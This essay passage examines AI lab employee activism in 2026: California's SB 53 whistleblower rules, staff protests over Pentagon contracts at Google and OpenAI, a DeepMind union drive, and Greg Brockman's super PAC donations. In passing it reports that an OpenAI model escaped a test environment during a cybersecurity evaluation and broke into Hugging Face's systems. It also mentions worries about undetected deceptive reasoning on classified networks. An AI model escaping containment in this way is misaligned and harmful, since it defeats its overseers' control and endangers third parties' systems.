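More signatures might not have changed the outcome either. Newsom had much less to lose by refusing than OpenAI's board did in 2023, because the employees who signed were not withholding anything from him. They could only try to persuade him with their expertise, and powerful figures and groups were arguing the other side, including Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor and the US Chamber of Commerce.

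### Whistleblower law since 2026

In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish information about how they manage severe risks and includes some of the protection the right-to-warn signatories had wanted.

The main whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or certain colleagues with power to investigate, and they need only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

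In court, the employee must show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and normally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

Older California law protects all employees who report legal violations to the authorities, including those outside the covered group. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, SB 53 widens what they can report because it forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or to disregard their own published safety frameworks. An engineer who sees such a company break a published safety commitment can therefore report it as a legal violation.

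But the gaps are large. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person falls outside the definition, whatever its size. It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. A broad reading includes anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one includes only part of the safety team.

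The law's whistleblower protections exclude contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their removal among the late changes to the bill. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blamed late amendments for weakening the bill. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, which is trivial for a large developer with over $500 million in annual revenue, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost it far more.

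SB 53 would probably not have solved Kokotajlo's problem. It would have protected some reports to the attorney general, but he wanted to keep the right to criticise OpenAI in public, and the law does not expressly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. A company could apparently still ask a departing researcher for a lifelong promise not to criticise it, as long as the contract allowed the reports that the law protects. Former OpenAI staff who criticise the company in public depend mainly on its May 2024 concession and on general employment law for protection.

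Proving retaliation is also difficult. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that outsiders can almost never establish the real reason in such cases. SB 53's burden of proof would help an employee in her position only if her report qualified, and child safety does not obviously fit the definition of catastrophic risk. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said their case, too, would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

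As of August 2026, no federal law specifically protected AI workers in private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, partly in response to restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which also covered contractors.

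Grassley's bill would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have struggled to show that it threatened $1 billion in damage, but could much more easily have called it a substantial and specific danger.

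Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a bill under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill could remove the protections that California's SB 53 gives lab employees before any federal protections replace them.

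## Staff opposition to Pentagon terms at Google and OpenAI in 2026

In early 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI tried to stop their companies from selling AI to the US military without firm limits on its use, but both companies signed agreements with the Pentagon. These employees should have had more leverage than the lab employees who supported SB 1047, because they were appealing to executives who depended on their work rather than to a governor who did not.

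The dispute began with Anthropic, whose $200 million contract with the Pentagon ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop those limits and allow "all lawful use" of its Claude models. Pentagon officials objected that such limits gave a private company too much influence over critical government work, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an account by a former research scientist there, says defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to cancel the contract, force Anthropic to supply the models under the Defense Production Act, and name the company a supply-chain risk. That label, normally used for compromised foreign firms, bars military contractors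 from using the supplier. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the label.

### Three letters and a court brief

Over the next two months, staff at the two companies signed three letters and a court brief. The publicly available text contains no threat to resign.

| Document | Signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided", from 26 February | Nearly 1,000 at Google and OpenAI | Both companies should refuse the Pentagon's terms |
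| Petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, late February | About 250 at Google | Dean should try to stop any deal without the two limits |
| Court brief, 9 March | 37 at Google and OpenAI | The court should side with Anthropic |
| Letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, 27 April | More than 600 at Google | Google should refuse all classified military work |

Signatories of the first letter wanted the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together", as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported. They objected to domestic mass surveillance and to "autonomously killing people without human oversight", the two uses Anthropic had ruled out. The organisers, who came from outside the companies, checked that signatories worked there but let them stay anonymous in public.

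Lee (2026), a Business Insider reporter, counted 176 signatories from Google and 47 from OpenAI on Thursday 26 February. By Saturday there were 573 and 93, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the total eventually approached 1,000. Google employed about 187,000 people, so Saturday's 573 signatories were about 0.3 percent of its staff. OpenAI's 93 would have been 12 percent of its staff in November 2023, but the company had grown a great deal since then.

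It made sense to address both companies at once because the Pentagon could respond to one lab's refusal by going to another. If four labs could supply it and each independently had a 70 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be only 24 percent. A joint refusal by Google and OpenAI would have made a refusal by all four more likely, but it would not have left the Pentagon without AI. Turner, who wanted Google to refuse, concedes that Elon Musk's xAI would have supplied its models regardless.

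The brief came after Anthropic challenged its designation in court. The nonprofit Protect Democracy put it together. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reported 37 signatories, who supported Anthropic's concerns as experts working for its competitors. They signed in their personal capacities. Dean, the most prominent of them, broke with Google's silence by signing.

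A court brief puts no direct pressure on the signatories' employers, but this one made Google look like a less reliable supplier. The New York Times reported on 18 March, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were already wary of Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. A former official said the Google signatures added to those worries. Turner counts this as a partial success, and it may have slowed the deal. It could also have backfired, because a customer who fears a supplier will back out has good reason to demand a contract that gives the supplier no veto.

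The demands in the April letter went much further than those in the first. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported that more than 20 directors and vice presidents had signed it, along with senior DeepMind researchers. The signatories argued that Google could not monitor its models on classified networks, which are cut off from the outside, and would have to trust the Pentagon's assurances. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quoted their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". Turner signed the letter although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit to set.

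### What the two companies signed

Altman had said publicly that week that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. A source told Axios that the company hoped to enforce them by keeping the right to strengthen its monitoring, having researchers with security clearances track how the military used its models, and running the models only in the cloud, which would keep them off devices such as autonomous weapons.

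Altman announced OpenAI's own agreement hours after Anthropic's collapsed. He had been negotiating it while making those statements, according to The Atlantic's reporting, as summarised by the Ukrainian site Hvylya. OpenAI said its agreement protected the same limits, though Turner notes that some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

If OpenAI's description was accurate, its staff got much of what they wanted, and the Pentagon gave OpenAI terms it had just punished Anthropic for seeking. That would be odd, which is a reason to take the analysts seriously. But the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier's power to enforce them. In that case, both companies could have asked for similar limits even though only OpenAI got a deal. Either way, OpenAI did not stand with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and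 robotics work, left over the controversy.

Google signed its classified agreement on 27 April, hours after more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Turner therefore considers the limits non-binding and weaker than OpenAI's. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he was "incredibly ashamed".

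Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, addressed the staff's concerns the next day, according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). Management told employees that giving the military access to Google's commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible way to support national security. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, argued in an interview that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He said Google therefore had to work with governments, as long as the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

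Voters can remove a government that misuses AI, but they cannot remove Google's management, so it is not obvious that a company should have the final say over lawful military operations. Google had shown that it could refuse weapons work. On 11 February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, officially citing a lack of resources. The staff letters cannot have caused the withdrawal, because the first came two weeks later.

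Turner's best reply to Hassabis's test is that Google cannot weigh a use's benefits against its harms if it never learns what the use is, and the military is unlikely to report back from a classified network. Turner also worries that nobody there would be trained to check the models' written reasoning for signs of deception, so a misaligned system could do serious damage unnoticed. This second objection is about AI safety in the narrower sense, whereas most of his campaign was about how people might use AI.

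### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google DeepMind

Turner's first demand came in January 2026, after federal officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti. He wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration enforcement agencies. He considered a petition but noted that Google had already ignored a large one on the subject. He also doubted that Google would care if 100 research engineers resigned. He reasoned that a few hard-to-replace people mattered far more, and that he might need only one of them.

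He had Dean in mind, who had been Google's thirtieth employee and co-led its work on Gemini, its main AI model. Dean had criticised the immigration agencies on social media. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind had signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. When Turner wrote to him on 9 February, Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch.

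The Pentagon issued its ultimatum to Anthropic before the lunch. Turner was at an International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference in Paris, where he asked two famous scientists for public support. Yoshua Bengio's office declined. Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, agreed to seek a statement from the association and told the audience that the association would probably poll its members. It held no poll and issued no statement. Turner says its interim director gave him several reasons, the last being that Anthropic had by then made its own statement.

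Turner had more success with colleagues. He posted a call to "stand strong with Anthropic" in an internal discussion channel, where more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He then approached those people privately about the petition to Dean. He recruited eight of the 18 people from Google DeepMind who signed the court brief and introduced Dean to the brief.

Throughout March, senior managers assured Turner that Google would not accept "all lawful use". He disagreed and circulated a memo explaining that he expected the company to give in because it sold a great deal to the government, was exposed to antitrust action, and had complied with the authorities in less important cases.

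He also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal, so that anyone willing to confront Pichai would have something specific to ask for. It contained two standards:

- A human would have to keep appropriate control over each use of force in which Google's AI selected and engaged a target.
- The military could not use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already specific subjects of an investigation.

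Under Turner's plan, a seven-person body appointed by the chief scientist would advise on contracts. Management could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose that management had done so. Turner gave Google Cloud two seats and capped delays at ten days to make the plan easier for the sales side to accept. An expert on military law told him the plan was "actually pretty good".

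Turner presented the proposal to Dean over lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean head the review body. Dean did not take up the idea. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter account, Turner says he wanted Dean to threaten to leave. Several senior employees had indicated that they would also take a firm stand with Pichai if Dean did, which was the closest anyone came to a joint threat.

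Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not reply until he reminded them. One then referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. The Pentagon had given all its AI contractors until 8 July to accept its terms, so Turner asked the senior staff to decide either way and offered to fly to London to answer questions. He heard nothing more. He learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 pm on 27 April and left Google on 9 June.

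Turner describes private conversations only in outline, so outsiders can't check much of his account. His messages, the proposal and the dates are easier to trust than his reading of other people's motives. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that a real threat would have won at least one binding term. That is plausible, but Dean might have made the threat and failed if Pichai feared the government more than losing Dean.

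Later events support Turner's view that Dean had leverage. On 5 August, Dean and several other senior researchers announced they were leaving, and Dean said Pichai had held several meetings to try to keep his group. They left to found a startup, and Turner acknowledges that nothing public connects their departure with the Pentagon deal.

Anger over military work may still have hurt Google. Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive of DeepMind the same day, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites current and former employees who said the lab was in trouble. They mentioned the fight over defence contracts, but also delayed models and the loss of prominent colleagues (Fortune, 2026). Turner knew of only one person besides himself who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Resignations after a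 contract is signed can influence the next decision, but management had no reason to consider them in April unless it expected them.

### Why the result differed from November 2023

Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together in November 2023, but nobody made such a threat in 2026. About 0.3 percent of Google's workforce signed the 2026 letter, and none of them said in it that they would leave. That share understates the signatories' importance, since many worked at DeepMind and some were senior, but Google could reasonably expect nearly all of them to stay in their jobs.

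They also had no obvious place to go as a group, whereas OpenAI's staff had Microsoft in 2023. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and six other AI companies within days of the April letter. Anthropic would have been the natural choice for someone leaving on principle, but it made no public offer to hire them all. Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and left without another job.

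Even a credible threat might have failed, because the government had made refusal so expensive. Google had just watched the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from its business customers. To use invented figures, suppose Google saw a one in five chance that refusing would bring retaliation costing it $10 billion. The expected cost of granting the staff's demand, C, would then be $2 billion, before counting the lost contract. If management saw a one in ten chance that 600 people would resign, then under the rule p × L > C it should have given in only if losing them would cost more than $20 billion, or about $33 million each.

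Employees also had financial reasons not to protest. In 2023 the board's decision endangered a share sale that staff wanted, whereas a Pentagon contract did not threaten the value of Google's stock. If anything, employees with a lot of stock had reason to worry about what the government would do if Google refused. They also had to persuade their own senior managers. Murati signed first in 2023, which made signing safe for everyone below her, while Dean was the only senior Google executive to take a public stand in 2026.

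Turner wrote that if his plan had depended on several senior people, Pichai could have offered them retention bonuses of $15 million each. Once a few accepted, he reasoned, the others would doubt that the threat could work and give up too. The public count and Microsoft's offer had spared OpenAI's staff this problem. Relying on Dean alone also avoided it, but when he declined, the campaign had no other plan of comparable strength.

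About five times as many employees joined the successful campaign against Project Maven in 2018 as signed the April letter, and no defence secretary was threatening Google at the time. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed the prohibition in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Management had set the rule, so it could change it without asking the staff who had fought for it.

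### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

On 5 May 2026, some DeepMind employees in London asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite as their representatives. They want an agreement that Google could not rewrite alone. Recognition would oblige management to bargain with them collectively, so they could influence decisions without organising a new petition for each contract.

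Computer Weekly specifies that the reported 98 percent vote for this was among CWU members at DeepMind, who had already chosen to join a union. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise, which was a fair description of the workforce as a whole.

The CWU wanted Google to end the use of its AI by Israel and the US military, AFP reported. The campaign grew out of anger that Google had dropped its commitment on weapons and surveillance, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. The workers also demanded an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google could still sign a contract and assign other people to it, so the right to refuse would stop a project only if so many employees refused that Google could not staff it.

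On 19 May Google turned down voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. Its spokesperson said the request was to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). In November Google also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, attributes this to a new law that gave unions a right to enter workplaces, so the agreement does not show that Google had become more supportive of the campaign.

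According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a union recognition ballot covering about 1,200 people was approaching by 1 December. The unions would win recognition if more people voted yes than no. The organisers hoped more than half of the office would take part, which would make a victory harder to dismiss as the work of a committed minority.

The campaign also drew attention to restrictions on what DeepMind staff may say. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had helped with the union effort, resigned because she feared that the company's military contracts did not guarantee enough human oversight of decisions to kill. She published her employment agreement, which banned her for life from expressing negative opinions about DeepMind. In early November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration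 with such terms among the London staff. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend them, including for people who have already signed. As with OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, publicity seems to have led management to reconsider a contract term that it could drop with little loss.

Military contracts will be much harder to change. Google argues that the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which customers the company serves. If Google is right, staff could win the ballot and still have no formal way to raise the issue that made many of them join. A right to refuse projects might be easier to get than a ban on military customers, since it concerns what employees have to do at work.

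The union's other source of leverage would be a strike. In May organisers were discussing "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini, according to JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize*. Liguori thinks AI companies could not withstand one, for much the same reasons that Belfield gave in 2020, but she told Steinhorn that she was not saying a strike was close. Organisers want recognition soon, before companies can argue that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

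## OpenAI staff and the president's political donations in 2026

In the first half of 2026, while lab employees were trying to keep the Pentagon from using their models, some OpenAI staff were also objecting to the personal political donations of the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife, Anna, had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict regulation of AI, and had paid half of it in 2025. In June 2026 Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more, which appeared to be a win for the employees who had objected.

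### What Leading the Future does

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) calls super PACs "Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees" in its *PAC Table 3a* (2026). By contrast, in the 2026 elections one person could give a candidate's campaign only $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election.

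Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, and AI companies and investors have used them heavily. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated groups before the 2026 midterm elections.

Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*). Its main aim is a single federal law that would override stricter state laws, according to Citation Needed's campaign finance tracker, *Leading the Future*. To back friendly candidates in both parties, the network spends on Democratic races through one affiliate, Think Big, and on Republican races through another, American Mission. A third affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit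 that runs advertisements and does not have to name its donors.

The group denies that it opposes regulation in general. Its spokesperson told Rozen that it wants members of Congress who will pass a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", and Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". It is reasonable to prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, but Congress had not passed such a law, so overriding the states first could leave developers with very few rules.

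The group's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who wrote an AI regulation bill and ran for Congress in 2026. Citation Needed counts $8.2 million in spending against him, more than the network spent on any other candidate.

The Brockmans were among the group's founding donors. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its official filing for 2025, lists $12.5 million from each of them on 12 September. Together they supplied half of contributions that year, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz supplied nearly all the rest.

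The other $25 million was due in 2026. In February the super PAC told The New York Times that the money would arrive in the first quarter (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Andreessen Horowitz's founders made their second payment, also $25 million, on 11 February. The Brockmans did not make theirs. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still listed their contributions at $12.5 million each as of 31 March.

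### The dispute inside OpenAI

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor based on internal Slack messages, gives the fullest account of what happened inside the company. Employees were complaining about the donations by February, shortly after they appeared in the super PAC's filing. Some saw them as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Stan summarises.

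In May the dispute came up at a meeting with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global head of policy. Brockman told an interviewer that month that he did not agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions.

On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed for employees a blog post about the company's political position. In it, OpenAI wrote that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity. This formally separated the company from the super PAC but left Brockman free to make the second payment. It was also unlikely to satisfy anyone who thought a president's politics inevitably affect how the public and lawmakers see his company.

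One employee then warned that researchers might leave for Anthropic, and 24 colleagues reacted with "agree". That number equals about 3 percent of OpenAI's staff in 2023, and the company had grown much larger by 2026. The reaction did not commit anyone to leaving, since employees could agree that some researchers might go without intending to go themselves.

Still, Anthropic was a sensible destination for someone who objected to Brockman's politics, because it was funding the opposing side. Rozen reports that Anthropic had given at least $40 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes federal laws overriding state AI rules.

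Brockman replied to the discontent on 11 June, writing that he felt terrible that Leading the Future kept "reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) includes a longer extract, in which he wrote that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". The couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time." He did not say that the first gift had been a mistake, and "at this time" left open the possibility of donating again.

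### Whether employees forced him

The word "forced" in the headline of Lovely's article implies that Brockman would have paid if staff had stayed quiet. The timing makes that uncertain. The second gift was already more than two months late when he wrote to staff, so he may have been hesitating well before anyone mentioned Anthropic. The February complaints came early enough to have caused the delay, but it could have had many other causes.

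Brockman also reportedly had his own doubts about the campaign against Bores. His public remark in May about the group's spending supports this, because it came before the June exchanges. He could have been preparing an excuse to give in to his staff, but he could equally well have meant it. Spending millions to defeat one state legislator gave Bores a great deal of attention, and a donor who cared about AI's reputation might well have disliked that.

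The retention argument is the best reason to think staff mattered. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports an OpenAI investor as saying that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers. Pay packages for the most sought-after researchers had reached hundreds of millions of dollars the year before, so even a few departures could have cost OpenAI more than the gift was worth. However, the investor was speaking about the industry in general, not about Brockman's thinking in June.

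It was also unusually cheap for him to give in. Brockman was making the decision with his own money, and cancelling the gift left him $25 million richer. If he valued the gift's political effects at V million dollars, the cost of conceding in the rule p × L > C was only

C = V − 25

A hypothetical example shows how much his doubts could have mattered. InternetUA's *Дружина співзасновника OpenAI стала одним із найбільших спонсорів Республіканської партії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Vanity Fair article, puts the Brockmans' fortune at almost $30 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that $20 billion of it is OpenAI stock and that losing several good researchers would lower the company's value by 0.1 percent. The couple would lose $20 million.

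| What the second gift was worth to Brockman | Cost of cancelling it | Chance of departures needed to change his mind |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $15 million | More than 75 percent |
| $30 million | $5 million | More than 25 percent |
| $26 million | $1 million | More than 5 percent |

A vague warning with 24 reactions could easily have swayed the president if he had come to think the money was barely worth spending, but would hardly have done so if he was sure of the cause. His doubts and the staff's pressure are therefore compatible explanations, and both may have been necessary.

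People outside OpenAI were also putting pressure on Brockman. By mid-June the organisers of the QuitGPT boycott claimed that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), a page on the public relations trade site Everything-PR. The Brockmans had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, so critics were objecting to more than the AI donations.

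Brockman told only his staff about the decision, and it stayed out of the press until The New York Times reported it on 30 September, more than three months later. This suggests that he had employees in mind, because he would presumably have told the public if he had mainly wanted to calm it. He may have kept quiet to avoid embarrassing the super PAC or its allies in Washington, but his message was mostly about the distraction to "people here".

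Several other pressures mentioned in the press came too late to explain his decision. OpenAI did not disclose its agents' break-in at Hugging Face until July. Yildirim reports that in September about 100 Democratic campaign staff urged their party's leaders to reject Leading the Future's money. He had written to staff before these events, though they may have discouraged him from changing his mind.

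Later accounts mostly give employees part of the credit. Curi (2026) wrote in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman dropped the gift "in part because of an internal revolt". Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded to oppose Leading the Future, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, although it had an interest in claiming a victory. The evidence that staff helped persuade Brockman is much stronger than the evidence that they forced him. Staff pressure probably made the second gift less likely, and it was almost certainly the reason Brockman addressed the matter when he did.

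Some researchers told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company went on to support a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the technology's rapidly advancing capabilities drive the company's policy. Sources close to the AI companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. All three explanations would fit the change in policy, so the change alone does not show which is right.

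### The $25 million reported in October

On 21 October 2026, Rozen reported for Reuters that Leading the Future was "backed with a $25 million donation from Brockman and his wife", but she did not date the gift. A reader could easily have concluded that Brockman had quietly paid the second instalment after all. Such a payment would have undone whatever the staff had achieved.

He almost certainly had not. Rozen herself mentions that the couple had backed out of a pledge to give "another $25 million", so the donation she describes must be the first one. The Vanity Fair article that InternetUA summarised on 3 November likewise dates the first $25 million to 2025 and treats the second as abandoned.

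The election records are consistent with this. In early December, Citation Needed's tracker still listed only the two gifts of 12 September 2025 under the Brockmans' names. It put the main super PAC's total for the election cycle at $75.1 million, which included $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $25 million from the Brockmans' 2025 gifts and $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity. These amounts add up to the full total, so it includes no other large donation.

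The filings would not yet show a gift made after the period they cover. They also would not show a gift to Build American AI, the affiliated nonprofit, because it does not disclose its donors. There is no evidence that the Brockmans gave to the nonprofit, but staff who wanted to check that their president had kept his word could check only for gifts to the super PACs.

The money the Brockmans withheld does not seem to have restricted Leading the Future much. Its network reported $34 million in cash in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. That was more than the Brockmans had withheld. The network had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October. The staff had distanced OpenAI somewhat from the super PAC, which has some value to people who work there, but they had probably not changed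 what voters saw.

They had not saved Bores either. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June, twelve days after Brockman's message.

### What employees gave

Some OpenAI employees also put their own money into the elections. In July, Stan reports, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. The alliance had launched the month before as a $5 million super PAC of technology workers and unions (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Curi found that the alliance and an affiliated nonprofit had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. OpenAI employees supplied a small part of that total, less than 2 percent if they gave little beyond the July pool.

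Others supported Bores. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that the OpenAI employees who donated the most gave "hundreds of thousands of dollars" to him and to groups backing him. Anthropic's employees mostly gave in line with their own chief executive, which is much easier and puts no pressure on management.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
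|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | At least $40 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| A group of OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | More than $200,000 |
| OpenAI's top-donating employees | Bores and groups backing him | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |

The Brockmans' gift was up to 125 times as large as the employees' pool for Guardrails Alliance. The employees could afford to narrow the gap considerably. One percent of the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI paid current and former staff for stock in August 2026 would be $70 million, nearly as much as Leading the Future's main committee had raised. Most of the sellers surely had other plans for the money, and some must agree with Brockman. But the equity that gave staff a reason to protect the company in 2023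 can also fund political causes that its leaders dislike.

Donating avoids the coordination problem that makes a threat to resign difficult. An employee who gives $10,000 does not need to know what her colleagues will do or get management to agree to anything, and she keeps her job and her remaining stock. She does give up privacy, because super PACs have to report the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in a year. An OpenAI researcher who funds the president's opponents is therefore acting more openly than the four current OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter anonymously in 2024.

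However, spending more money does not reliably win elections. The two largest AI networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, according to The Intercept's analysis. If Citation Needed's figure of $8.2 million against him is measured the same way, the other $13 million or so supported him and came from Public First, the network that Anthropic helped to fund. Bores lost even though the networks spent more supporting him than opposing him. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

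Curi reports that some Democrats have also criticized Guardrails Alliance for opposing others in their party, warning that this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. An employee who donates to such a group has to trust its political judgement, as Brockman trusted Leading the Future's before finding that he disagreed with some of its spending.

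## The July 2026 statement on pacing AI development

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development in case that became necessary. Several of the companies' executives also signed it, whereas the staff who objected to Pentagon contracts and to Brockman's donations that year were opposing their own executives.

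*More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and broken into Hugging Face's systems, which had alarmed people across the industry. The disclosure probably explains the speed of signing better than the request itself, since the signatories did not mention the incident and the idea was older. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism on 4 June. Hassabis had proposed an international standards body in mid-July.

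### What the signatories asked for

Pacing the Frontier (2026) says that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. It says society may then need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole field. The signatories therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop those tools.

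The signatories did not ask any company to slow down or pause, and they set no deadline. They did not specify what would justify slowing down or who would enforce it. They also did not say they would resign, strike or refuse any work if the government ignored them.

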